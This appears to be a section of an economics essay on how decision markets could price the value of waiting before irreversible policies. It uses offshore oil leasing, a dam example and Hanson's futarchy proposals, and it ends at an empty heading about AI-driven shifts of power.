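The D.C. Circuit called its holding narrow. An agency may not replace a well-established quantitative method with a verbal discussion because the discussion is more convenient. The judges also suggested that refusing to quantify might be irrational once the method was in common use. One judge dissented, but only because he thought the group had no standing to sue.

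The court's description of the value of waiting combines foreseeable progress, such as cheaper and safer drilling, with news that might change the plan, such as a discovery about how oil spills affect Arctic wildlife. Only the news contributes to QOV. An analyst can estimate the value of foreseeable progress from past trends in costs and accidents. The value of news is harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely each discovery is and how the department would respond.

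Selling a lease also gives the buyer much of the government's choice about when to drill, because the buyer doesn't have to drill at once. The company will choose the time that suits its profits, and has little reason to wait for news about damage it won't have to pay for. The same court dismissed the group's claims under a separate environmental law as premature, because the government makes no irreversible commitment until it issues leases.

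The department's next plan, for 2017 to 2022, scheduled ten lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico, one in Cook Inlet, Alaska, and none in the Chukchi or Beaufort Seas. Its analysts have also used hurdle prices to help decide when to lease, and *Economic Analysis Methodology*, from the department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, has a chapter on them. A hurdle price is the oil or gas price below which waiting would be better than leasing an area now. The calculation includes assumptions about environmental and social costs as well as the companies' own costs. But subtracting an assumed amount for environmental damage doesn't measure what the department could learn about that damage by waiting.

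Congress has since taken part of the decision away from the department. In December 2023 the Biden administration approved a plan with only three sales, all in the Gulf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2025). A 2025 law then required 30 sales. BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* describes a first proposal for 34 more, in three of the country's four offshore regions.

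MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) reports that the third required sale offered more than 81 million acres in August 2026. Twelve companies bid on about 0.4 percent of that area. The department can still learn from each sale and set the terms of the next, but it can't use what it learns to cancel a required sale unless Congress changes the law.

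## How a decision market could price waiting

The Center for Sustainable Economy's challenge to the offshore leasing plan failed partly because it had no established method for pricing the value of waiting. Livermore (2013) argues that agencies mishandle this value because they often frame drilling as a now-or-never choice. A decision market could price it without an agency having to assign a probability to every possible discovery. Traders betting on what will happen if the government waits have to judge what it might learn and how it would respond.

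### What the rejection price includes

Suppose a government is considering the project that costs 1 and pays 4 or 0, with β = 0.9. It opens one market on national welfare if it adopts the project today, and another on national welfare if it rejects the project forever. If prices are measured in today's terms as gains over a world without the project, they should be 1 for adopting and 0 for rejecting. The government therefore adopts the project, even though waiting for the news is worth 1.35. A similar pair of markets would lead the agency to build the dam.

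If rejection isn't final and traders are sure the government will reconsider once it knows the payoff, the rejection price will be 1.35. The market will then reject the project for now, and nobody will have to calculate an option value.

But traders may doubt that the government will reconsider. If they put the chance at 60 percent, rejection is worth only 0.81, and the market favors adopting now. Rejection is worth more only if the chance exceeds about 74 percent. The market's advice is still good, because a government that seldom reopens a question loses most of a project's value by rejecting it.

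In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson treats the possibility of later adoption as a problem. If traders are nearly certain that the government will soon adopt a proposal anyway, the two prices will be almost equal, and a government that requires a clear difference before acting may never adopt it. He suggests first proposing a commitment not to adopt the policy for a long time if it fails in the next round. That commitment would make the difference between the prices large.

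This commitment works well for a good policy when no news is coming. For the 4-or-0 project, it would cut the rejection price from 1.35 to 0 and make adopting today look best. The government can avoid this mistake by having traders evaluate the commitment too. The government would adopt at once and gain 1 with the commitment, but would wait and gain 1.35 without it, so traders would favor leaving the question open.

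### A market with an option to wait

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson suggests a more direct method for a government that doesn't know when it will want to decide. Just before each date on which it could act, the government opens a new market in which one option is to wait and decide later.

For the 4-or-0 project, today's market has three contracts: adopt now, never adopt, and wait. Each pays according to long-run welfare. The government takes the option with the highest price, and the operator refunds all bets on the other two. If the government waits, the next market opens after the news arrives. Adopting is then worth 3 if the news is good and −1 if it is bad, while never adopting is worth 0 either way.

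The wait contract pays out on whatever follows from the government's later choice, so it should sell for 1.35 today, and the government waits. The difference between the wait and never prices is the irreversibility premium, QOV plus SOV. The wait price already includes this premium, so the government can compare it directly with the price of adopting now.

The wait price also reflects the risks of delay, such as the chance that nobody will be able to build the project later or that a future government will misread the news. Errors in the welfare measure affect it too, as they do every other price.

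A decision market can include a pilot as a fourth option. For the project that pays 1.5 or 0, where only acting reveals the payoff, a pilot that builds a tenth of the project would have the highest price, so the market would select that small, irreversible step.

The never option will seldom win, since a government that waits can still reject the project later. It could win if uncertainty were costly, for instance if nobody would invest in a town that the government might flood.

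### Recovering quasi-option value from the prices

Separating QOV from SOV requires one more contract, on a binding promise to adopt the project next period regardless of what anyone learns. Hanson doesn't propose this contract. The derivation is original and combines his market with Traeger's definitions.

A promise to build the 4-or-0 project next period is worth 0.9. Postponing without news means planning either to adopt later or never to adopt, so its value is the higher of the promise and never prices, and

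QOV = wait price − max(promise price, never price) = 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45

The formula gives the right QOV for each of the earlier projects:

| Project | β | Now | Never | Promise | Wait | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 0 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 or 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

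If a policy could be adopted on any of several dates, the market needs a promise contract for each date, and the formula uses the highest of their prices. The same prices give the ordinary value of information, which is the highest price among all the contracts minus the highest price among the now, never and promise contracts.

There is almost no reason to choose the promise, because a government that waits can do everything it would have promised to do and can also change its mind. Traders who bet on the promise therefore expect a refund and have little reason to price it carefully. A careless price of 0.7 would put QOV at 0.65, and one of 1.1 would put it at 0.25.

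The government could give traders a reason to price the promise carefully by occasionally choosing it at random. Each such choice would cost the government 0.45, which is the QOV, so a 1 percent chance would cost 0.0045 on average. But the government would have to keep the promise even if it learned that the project pays nothing. If traders expected it to back out, they would price the promise like the wait contract, and the measured QOV would fall toward zero.

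*Information Markets* proposes that when an agency drops a policy, traders should get the market price from just before the decision. This would reward them for moving the promise price, but the reward would depend on what other traders believed, and there would be no outcome to check those beliefs against.

A second layer of markets avoids the need for the promise. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests letting traders forecast what a conditional contract will sell for just before a decision. Here, they would forecast next period's price for adopting the project, which should be 3 or −1. The average is 1, worth 0.9 today, which matches the value obtained with the promise. The weak point is the price after bad news, because the government won't adopt the project then and bets on adoption will be refunded. If that price stopped at −0.2 instead of −1, the measured QOV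 would be only 0.09.

These difficulties affect only the measurement of QOV. To choose between acting and waiting, the government needs only the prices of those two options.

### The two-coin experiment

Even those two prices can mislead if information that affects the decision arrives after they are set. This error is called decision selection bias, and Hanson listed it as a potential problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*.

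The blogger Dynomight devised a test with two coins, and Bolton Bailey ran it on Manifold, a play-money betting site. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. A contract on each coin pays $1 for heads. One day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The operator then flips the coin with the higher closing price and refunds all bets on the other.

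Before the news, coin A is the better choice by one cent. But *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders quickly bid coin B up to 90 cents. This made sense because if coin B turns out to be the tails coin, the market will choose coin A and they will get their money back. If it is the heads coin, the market will choose it and they will collect $1.

Hanson's analysis allows for some mistakes. If the market chooses the wrong coin a fraction α of the time, coin B is worth

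0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

This is about 90 cents if α is 14 percent. It falls to 59 cents only if α is 50 percent, meaning the choice is unrelated to the news.

The high price of coin B reflects a gain that comes from being able to choose after the news. Someone who must choose at once can get 60 cents by taking coin A. Someone who can wait for the news takes coin B if it is the heads coin and coin A otherwise, which is worth 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0.60, or about 84 cents. The QOV is the difference, about 24 cents. Without mistakes, coin B would sell for 40 cents more than coin A, and the market would choose it 59 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives the same 24 cents.

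In this version, the market still chooses correctly because prices adjust before trading closes. The risk is that someone will act on the earlier prices. Dynomight then described a version in which prices can be wrong when the decision is made. Each day, the operator draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number does nothing.

Trading is equally likely to end before or after the news arrives. Until one of these happens, coin B is worth about 74 cents, so if trading ends first, the market chooses it over the slightly better coin A. That mistake costs a cent. If coin B had only a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin, it would still sell for about 62 cents and the market would still choose it, but the mistake would cost 15 cents.

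Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices, but he blames the arrival of information between pricing and decision. His three-option market removes that gap. Each day, the market chooses coin A, coin B or waiting before any more news can arrive. Coin A sells for 60 cents and coin B for 59. The price of waiting now includes the value of learning, so it is about 84 cents, or about 72 if the operator's draw can still force an early choice.

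### Whether the wait contract escapes the bias

The wait contract is unbiased if no relevant news can come out between the day's prices and the day's decision, and if officials know nothing that traders don't. Later news then affects only what the government does after choosing to wait, and the wait price should include that.

A small chance of a leak can change the result. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the payoff of the 4-or-0 project leaks after trading closes but before officials act. If it leaks, officials will adopt the project when the payoff is 4 and wait when it is 0. If it doesn't, they will follow the prices.

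If traders expect the prices to favor adoption, they know that the government will wait only after bad news, when the project is worthless. The wait contract therefore sells for 0. The adopt contract sells for about 1.11, more than its true value of 1, because the government also adopts when good news leaks. When nothing leaks, the government adopts, as traders expected, and loses 0.35.

The result is no better if traders expect the government to wait. The government would then adopt only after good news, so traders would bid the adopt contract toward 3, well above the wait contract's 1.28. A government that followed those prices would adopt without waiting for news.

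Both calculations assume that no single trader can change the decision. But a rich trader could buy wait contracts until their price passed 1.11. The government would then wait unless good news leaked, and each wait contract would be worth 1.28 on average. Other traders could bid the adopt contract up again, but anyone who pushed it above 1.28 would cause the government to adopt the policy and would own contracts worth only 1.11. The market can therefore lead to the right choice even when the losing option has the wrong price, if some traders have enough money and confidence to change the decision.

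### Hanson's remedies

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example in which traders know only roughly what a company's stock would be worth if the board kept or dumped the CEO, while the board will know both values exactly. Dumping the CEO is better on average. But each price averages only the cases in which the board would make that choice, and these averages favor keeping the CEO. Hanson built the example as a worst case, and his other diagrams suggest that such reversals are rare.

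He recommends several precautions:

- Let people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, or publish what they know.
- Let the market make the decision, so that officials can't act on information missing from the prices.
- Announce a short period in which prices will count, so that traders don't worry about later news.
- Subsidize trading heavily just before that period, to draw out private information in time.

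A government considering an irreversible policy can often follow this advice by scheduling a scientific report for the week after a market closes, so that the wait contract includes the report's value. A comment on *Futarchy Details* compares the bias to the convexity of a financial option, because bad news cancels the bet while good news raises its value. A sponsor could exploit this by proposing something highly uncertain and arranging for news to arrive before the decision, so the government should be suspicious if a sponsor promises an important announcement while trading is open.

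Alexander's second layer of markets can also correct for news that arrives before a decision. In his example, there is a 25 percent chance that someone strikes oil before an election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans. The Democrats' policies would add three percentage points more to GDP than the Republicans' whether or not oil is found. Ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points, because Republicans win more often when there is oil. Forecasts of the election-eve prices show the full three-point gap. Alexander acknowledges that some bias remains if voters act on information that traders still lack on election eve.

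### The objection that prices show correlation

Dynomight's objection applies beyond the coin experiment. A conditional market estimates how things will go if the government adopts a policy, but adoption may be a sign of something else, so the prices can be confounded in the same way as observational statistics. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015 with an imaginary election in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whoever takes office. An attack is still more likely in the worlds where one candidate wins than in those where the other does, so a conditional market would wrongly favor one of them.

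The Manifold newsletter replies that the coin experiment is an edge case, much like gerrymandering in a republic. The experiment needs known odds, a reveal scheduled before the decision and a market that settles its own outcome. The newsletter also describes a best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors match in which a decision market chose the moves and won 4–3. This is weak evidence because a player choosing at random would win half of such matches.

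The defense that this problem is an edge case is especially weak for irreversible policies. Although known odds are rare, scheduled news is common, and the prospect of news is the main reason to wait. A government that uses these markets has to make sure the news can't arrive after the market sets the price but before the government decides.

#### A statue that signals good times

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that putting the market in charge won't remove the bias, because traders can create it themselves. Its example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that a country approves such things only in good times, they will treat approval as a sign of good times.

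Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely and that the welfare index will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times. The statue lowers the index by one point. If traders think that the market approves such statues 80 percent of the time in good times and 20 percent in bad times, the approve contract is worth 89 and the reject contract is worth 60, so the market approves a harmful policy. It could reject a useful bailout for the opposite reason, since a bailout is a sign that a crisis is near.

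When the decision depends only on the prices and traders know exactly when it will be made, they can see which option is about to win. They then learn nothing new about the economy from an approval, so the approve contract should fall to 74, while the reject contract is worth 75.

The reject contract may still sell for 60 if traders believe that only terrible news could stop the statue. Nobody loses money on that belief, because the operator refunds their bets. As in the leak example, a rich trader could exploit this by buying reject contracts until their price passed 74. The government would then reject the statue, and each contract would be worth 75 on average.

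So the objection is correct that putting the market in charge does not completely solve the problem. But it gives too little reason to think that such beliefs would usually survive, especially if traders could bet on the economy in a separate market that never cancels bets, because they would then have less reason to do so through the statue market.

Its main real-world evidence is a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of prediction markets inside Ford. Traders bet on whether customers would like certain car features, and the markets were far too optimistic about features with low and middling prices. Selection could explain this if traders assumed Ford would test only promising features. But Ford told the researchers that some of these markets covered features it never showed to customers, and that it may have canceled those bets. The apparent optimism may therefore partly reflect an error in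 how the data recorded canceled bets.

#### Forecasters who prefer predictable options

A related problem arises when a government pays experts for accuracy. An expert who thinks the 4-or-0 project is an even bet will score poorly on average if the government adopts it, because nobody can predict the result well. If the government never adopts it, the expert can predict the result perfectly, and may therefore understate the project's merits.

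*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes the formal results. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues later showed that a scoring rule can guarantee honesty if every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores account for those chances. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

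Hanson doubts that this matters when many traders compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives him some support. It describes a way to score several experts against one another, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. Every expert then has an expected score of zero in equilibrium, and nobody gains by steering the government toward a predictable option. The proof requires the government to judge each option by the most favorable forecast it receives. Under those conditions, the government can always choose the best option and still get honest forecasts.

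### Random decisions about irreversible policies

A random choice would not depend on anything that might otherwise explain the decision. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes canceling every bet 99.9 percent of the time and letting the government use the prices however it likes in those cases. The other 0.1 percent of the time, the government would choose an option at random, and the bets on that option would count. The adopt and wait contracts for the 4-or-0 project would then be worth 1 and 1.35, even if the news might leak.

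In this design, each contract pays only after a random draw, so the government's choices at other times don't affect its value. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is therefore wrong about this design when it replies that traders will still price in how the government uses the prices.

The warning about manipulation is more serious. Suppose a market settles at random 1 percent of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80 percent of the time. A contractor that keeps its own price high will usually win the contract, but its bets count only 0.5 percent of the time. It could afford to risk almost 160 times what the contract is worth. Honest traders would have to tie up similar sums for a tiny chance of profit.

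Defenders of random settlement answer that the sponsor can increase subsidies in the same proportion. A market that counts one time in a thousand would need $10 million in subsidies to offer the same expected reward as an ordinary market with $10,000. An insurer could supply the money for slightly more than $10,000, or traders could use the same money in a thousand markets, only one of which will count. Either arrangement might work, but critics point out that money has other uses while a market is open.

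#### When the random choice is permanent

Carrying out a bad policy at random still costs money. Building the dam instead of waiting loses $20 million on average, so a 1 percent chance of building it costs $200,000 per market. That might be a fair price for good advice if the government had to decide only once.

Hanson's wait option requires a new market at every decision date, and the chance of randomly adopting an irreversible policy accumulates across them. With a 1 percent chance of random adoption each month, the government would have about a 70 percent chance of building the dam within ten years, even if the prices in every market favored waiting. With a 0.1 percent monthly chance, the total would be about 11 percent. Keeping the total to about 1 percent over 120 monthly markets would require a chance of only about 1 in 12,000 in each, and the stakes would have to grow accordingly.

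As one commenter suggests, a government can give terrible options a smaller chance in the draw, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the prices. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, its chance must be one in a million to hold the draw's expected cost to $1 million. At those odds, a subsidy with an expected value of $10,000 would need $10 billion at stake.

Random delay loses much less. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes a market would otherwise accept, because dropping a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. The difference is greatest for irreversible policies, if rejection means only that the government will reconsider later. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.6, where adopting now is right, each delay loses 0.1, so a 5 percent chance of delay loses 0.005 on average.

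The market would also have to separate random delays from ordinary ones. In the leak example, random delays raise the wait price only from 0 to about 0.69, because bad news still causes about half of all delays. A separate contract that counts only random delays would sell for about 1.42, compared with 1.11 for adopting, so the government could see that it was acting too soon.

But the government couldn't follow this comparison automatically. If traders expected it to adopt only after good news, all the random delays would follow good news too. Adopting would sell for 3 and random delay for 2.7, so adopting would again look better. Random delay is therefore more useful for checking past decisions than for making the next one.

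#### Betting on the news itself

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying forecasters for predicting an observable proxy for the consequences of each option, which avoids the need for random decisions. For the 4-or-0 project, everyone will learn the payoff next period whether or not anyone builds, so traders can bet directly on whether it will be 4 or 0, and the operator never has to cancel those bets. An analyst can use their price to calculate QOV and the values of adopting now and of waiting.

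The analyst then has to estimate what the market would otherwise have priced, such as the chance that a later government will ignore the news. The method also requires evidence that doesn't depend on the decision. Traders can bet on a survey of the valley's wildlife that scientists will finish before any dam floods the valley, but not on an oil field that nobody will drill.

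## When an explicit premium is still needed

If traders price a wait contract well, the price already contains the irreversibility premium, and adding another one counts the same gain twice. At β = 0.6, adopting the 4-or-0 project today is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, of which SOV makes up 0.6 and QOV 0.3. An official who has heard that irreversible policies call for caution might add the 0.3 again, raising the wait price to 1.2, and the government would delay a project it should start today.

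The mistake reduces the payoff by 0.1 in this case. In general, waiting for the news is worth 1.5β, but counting QOV twice makes it appear to be worth 2β, so the error changes the decision when β is between 1/2 and 2/3. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that range corresponds to news arriving in roughly 8 to 14 years. The government should wait anyway if the news would come sooner, and adopting still has the higher value, even with the error, if it would come later.

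Traeger's rule calls for a premium if the market has prices only for adopting now and rejecting forever. A government can add the premium to the price of rejecting forever or use a wait contract, but it shouldn't do both. Anyone who wants a premium on top of the wait price has to show that the price omits a benefit of waiting.

### When bets settle too early

The most obvious omission is anything that happens after the bets settle. Suppose the dam agency's market pays out only on welfare over the next ten years. Building the dam brings $10 million in that time and waiting brings nothing, so the market favors building. Its prices leave out the later years, when the dam would be worth $100 million and the freedom to choose would be worth $130 million. A $30 million premium charged against building would correct the error exactly.

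But an early settlement date can also make a good policy look bad. If the 4-or-0 project pays off only after the bets settle, their prices reflect its cost but none of its benefits. Adopting then trades at −1 and waiting at about 0, although adopting is the better choice at β = 0.6. A premium on irreversible policies would make this error worse. The premium helps only when the later effects favor waiting, and an agency that knows whether they do could include those effects in the measure instead.

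In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson suggests two ways to include long-term effects in the measure of welfare. The government could define welfare as the average over the next twenty years plus some weight on welfare as officials will define it twenty years from now. Or it could combine this year's welfare with next year's total, which would itself include the following year's total, and so on. If later welfare is multiplied by 0.95 for each year, a loss fifty years away still counts for about 8 percent as much as the same loss today.

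In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson proposes giving perhaps 30 percent of the weight to a distant goal that a collapse of civilization would prevent, such as the date when a million people live in space. This would make traders care about some effects far in the future, but it would do little to protect the valley, since a country can flood it without delaying that date.

Later settlement ties up traders' money for longer. A trader who expects to make 10 cents on a 50-cent contract will wait a day for it, but over five years they could earn more from bonds. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains why this pulls prices toward the middle of their range. At a price of 20 cents, a bet on the event ties up 20 cents and a bet against it ties up 80, so fewer people are willing to bet against it and push the price lower.

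It is uncertain how much a long horizon biases prediction markets. An earlier study of 1,787 markets on the betting site Intrade found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders and found that extending the horizon from four days to two years added a bias of only 0.72 points. Paying interest on open bets removed about 83 percent of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17 to 62 percent. The simulated traders had the same information at both horizons, so the experiment isolates the cost of tying up money. But two years is short compared with the life of a dam, and language models may trade more rationally than people.

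Hanson's design already has a similar feature. Welfare contracts would pay in shares of a stock index fund or in inflation-indexed bonds, so traders would earn a normal return while they waited.

An irreversibility premium can't correct this bias and may add to it. Suppose the true values of adopting and waiting are 70 and 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the long horizon pulls both prices halfway to 50, leaving them at 60 and 58. Adopting still has the higher price, but a government that requires a three-point lead will wait, even though the true lead is four points.

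Forecasters may also expect news too soon. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that people on the forecasting site Metaculus substantially overstate the chance of an event that can occur early, apparently because an early event would prove them right sooner. If people who forecast the arrival of news do the same, they will overvalue waiting, and a premium would add to that error.

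### When the index leaves something out

An index that covers the right years can still measure the wrong things. Suppose it counts the dam's electricity but ignores the valley's species and scenery. Building now is worth at least $110 million by this index. Suppose also that a later government will look at the valley itself and build only if the valley turns out to be worth little. Waiting is then worth $50 million by the index, because the country gets the later electricity only half the time.

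The index therefore favors building by at least $60 million, although waiting is better by $20 million. Adding the QOV of $30 million wouldn't change the decision, because the premium would have to exceed $60 million. Nobody could calculate the premium needed without estimating what the valley is worth.

Delaying the dam would also achieve nothing if the later government followed the same index. That government would build the dam whatever scientists had learned about the valley, so the country would lose ten years of benefits worth $10 million and then flood the valley anyway.

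The better remedy is to put the valley into the index, even if the measurement is crude. Hanson suggests, for example, that several independent commissions could rank city centers by beauty, and the median ranking could count toward welfare. He argues that a noisy measure is no reason to leave something out, since traders are close to risk-neutral and can average over the noise.

A premium is easier to defend when people expect to find a flaw in the index but can't yet say what it is. They then have to learn both what the policy will do and what they should have been measuring. An ordinary wait contract covers only the first, because it pays according to welfare as the law defines it today.

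### Hanson's veto market

Hanson proposes a second market to catch flaws of this kind. He is concerned that elected representatives may correct a bad definition of welfare too slowly to prevent decisions that are expensive to undo. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone proposes a policy and names a short period in which the markets can approve it.
2. Traders estimate welfare, as defined today, with and without approval. The proposal fails unless approval is clearly better.
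3. Other traders estimate welfare as the law will define it after a delay, such as one year, again with and without approval. If approval is clearly worse, the proposal fails.
4. If it passes both tests, it becomes law immediately.

Both markets trade during the same period, so a sound policy doesn't have to wait a year. Someone who spots a flaw can bet in the second market that the representatives will agree and fix it in time.

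Suppose that a policy would raise welfare by 2 points as defined today, but would lower it by 6 points if the representatives added something they had overlooked. If there is a 20 percent chance that they will add it within a year, the policy's expected effect under next year's definition is

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4

The policy passes. Ignoring the margin that "clearly" requires, the market would veto it if the chance of a correction were above 25 percent.

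The veto can also account for the value of waiting, though Hanson doesn't develop this point. In the same example, suppose traders expect the government to reconsider a rejected policy next year, once it knows the new definition, and that a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5 percent. Rejection is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 2, or 1.52, by either definition. Approval is worth more than that under today's definition (2) but less under next year's (0.4), so the second market vetoes the policy. The government therefore waits until it knows the new definition, without anyone having to add a premium.

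If the policy were easy to repeal, the veto would matter much less, because the government could adopt the policy today and drop it when the definition changed.

A one-year delay misses flaws that take longer to recognize. If the chance of a correction is 10 percent a year, the policy has an expected effect of 1.2 points under next year's definition and passes easily. But the chance of a correction within ten years is 65 percent, and the expected effect under the definition in force by then is about −3.2. A government could use a longer delay for policies that are harder to reverse. The veto would still fail if the policy changed what the representatives value, because the policy would then pass under the later definition.

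#### The power it gives representatives

Hanson acknowledges that the veto may give more power to representatives with private information about how the definition will change. He thinks it is reasonable to accept this in order to avoid bad decisions.

The power could go beyond trading on inside information. In the example above, a group of representatives can block the policy by persuading traders that the chance of a correction is 30 percent rather than 20 percent. They need only a credible chance of winning a majority. Once the veto succeeds, they no longer have to propose the correction.

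Two features of the design limit this power. Representatives can use the veto to stop a policy but not to enact one. Hanson would also let courts strike down a definition of welfare that amounts to an order to adopt or reject a particular policy, so a threat to add a penalty for this one dam shouldn't move the price much.

The trade-off looks reasonable for policies that are hard to undo, but when a policy is easy to repeal, the veto adds little protection and gives representatives just as much power to obstruct. A government could therefore limit the second market to policies that would be hard to reverse, though Hanson doesn't propose this.

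### When nobody can collect

A market can't directly price an outcome in which it no longer exists. Hanson notes that bets can't pay off if the Earth is destroyed, so traders estimate welfare only for cases where it survives.

Suppose a policy would raise the welfare index from 60 to 62, but has a 5 percent chance of destroying the country and its markets. Traders who ignore the possible disaster will price approval at 62 and rejection at 60. If welfare after the disaster counts as 0, approval has an expected welfare of 0.95 × 62, or 58.9. Approval should therefore require an extra margin of 3.1 points.

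That hurdle is an expected loss rather than an option value. It would be needed even if the choice were now or never and nobody expected to learn anything. Any method of calculating QOV from the market's prices would miss it, because those prices exclude the disaster.

Hanson proposes changing the index. After the fact, officials would estimate how likely destruction had been and lower measured welfare accordingly. If traders expected officials to find that the policy had carried a 5 percent risk, they would pay only 58.9 for the approval contract.

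This gives traders a reason to study dangers that would otherwise cost them nothing. But it depends on survivors to judge risks that never came about, and they may conclude that the policy was safe because they are still alive. A finding of 2 percent would put approval at 60.8, enough for the policy to pass. Only a finding above about 3.2 percent would stop it.

Winnings can also become worthless even if the market survives. If a policy might bring to power a regime that confiscates traders' money, traders have little reason to bet on that outcome, and the price will again be too favorable to the policy.

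In an ordinary recession, the bias is the opposite. People are poorer and value each dollar more, so they give the recession more weight than its probability warrants. Hanson discusses this distortion and suggests adjusting the welfare measure and the asset that bets pay in. A premium that treated every bad outcome as underpriced would give recessions too much weight.

### When a later government ignores what it learns

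A low wait price needs no correction if it is low because traders doubt that a later government will act on the news.

The reason the government ignores the news also matters. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, suppose there is an even chance that the next government will ignore the news and build regardless. If that chance is the same for good and bad news, waiting is worth 0.9 plus half the QOV of 0.45, or 1.125, and the government should wait. Suppose instead that the next government always ignores bad news but never good news, perhaps because the project's backers have captured it. It still ignores the news half the time, but it now builds in every case, so waiting is worth only 0.9 and the government should adopt today.

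*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar point about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should preserve itself partly so that wiser descendants can decide whether its future is worth having. The essay replies that the inhabitants of the worst futures would be the least able or willing to make that decision well. It quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who agrees that the option value argument is weaker than many people think but still gives it some weight because later generations will know more.

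The same reasoning applies to less extreme choices. If a government is least likely to listen when it most needs to, an analyst who multiplies QOV by the average chance that it listens will overstate the value of waiting.

A premium does not make a later government listen. A law that requires a public review on a fixed date might, and so might a bond that the government forfeits if it skips the review. Hanson mentions bonds and reputation as ways governments could commit themselves, but warns that stronger commitments could let one generation take advantage of the next. Committing to hold a review carries less of that risk than committing to a particular decision.

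### Setting the premium

Some gaps will remain after a government has improved its index and added a veto. It could then require an irreversible policy to beat waiting by a set amount.

#### One fixed hurdle

The nearest precedent is Hanson's rule that a market must "clearly" favor a proposal. He suggests, for example, requiring a price difference of at least twice the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The rule applies to every proposal and protects against noisy prices. A separate, higher threshold for irreversible policies would extend his design.

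Such a hurdle is easy to explain and hard for officials to adjust in favor of a project they like. But someone has to decide which policies count as irreversible, and a sponsor could avoid the hurdle by adding a repeal clause that nobody would ever use or by dividing a project into stages that each look reversible. The same hurdle would also apply to building a highway and to causing a species' extinction, even though a highway is easier to undo.

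Hanson would let markets replace the basic rules with looser ones if traders expected that to raise welfare. This wouldn't work for a hurdle that makes up for a faulty index. Traders would judge the hurdle by the same index, so they would see only the measured benefits it blocked and back its removal. Legislators would have to bar the markets from changing it.

#### A hurdle that depends on reversal

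The following design is original. A companion market estimates what it would cost to reverse the policy and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The government then sets the hurdle at

m × min{L, k + (1 − s)L}

- m is the chance that people will come to regret the policy for reasons that today's prices leave out.
- L is the loss in that case if the policy stays in place.
- k is the cost of trying to reverse it.
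- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

The term in braces is the loss that remains after the government chooses either to live with the policy or to try to undo it, whichever leaves the smaller loss. For simplicity, the formula ignores harm done before the reversal and assumes that waiting would have avoided the loss.

The table uses m = 10 percent and L = $200 million for three hypothetical policies and compares the results with a fixed hurdle of $10 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

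| Policy | Cost of trying to reverse | Chance of success | Remaining loss | Scaled hurdle | Fixed hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tax | 2 | 100% | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Highway | 40 | 90% | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Release of a new insect | 30 | 5% | 200 | 20 | 10 |

The fixed hurdle is too high for the highway and too low for the insect. The scaled hurdle doesn't require classifying policies as reversible or irreversible, and a sponsor can lower it by making the project easier to undo.

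The companion market can't supply m or L. It shows how the hurdle should differ between policies that could do similar harm, but the government has to set the hurdle's overall level. It could start with how often people came to regret past policies for reasons the index had missed. That record will be little help with policies unlike any before them.

The bets also need careful settlement. If they depend on what the government spends on reversal, the price will reflect only the reversals that it thinks are worth trying. Suppose that undoing a policy would certainly work and is equally likely to cost $20 million or $300 million. With $200 million at stake, the government will try only if the cost is $20 million. If the operator refunds the bets when there is no attempt, the contract will sell for $20 million and the hurdle will be $2 million. But the remaining loss is $20 million half the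 time and $200 million the other half, so the hurdle should be $11 million.

The operator can avoid this by settling every bet using independent bids from contractors to undo the policy, whether or not the government hires one. That would work for a highway, but there may be no serious bids to remove an insect that has spread across a continent. The operator would then need a rule that treats the policy as permanent.

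Waiting can be irreversible too, so the government should calculate a hurdle for it in the same way. Suppose a program to save a species has a hurdle of $2 million, while waiting has a hurdle of $15 million because the species may die out in the meantime. The government should then adopt the program even if its estimated net benefit is up to $13 million lower than that of waiting.

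## Irreversible shifts of power and institutions caused by AI

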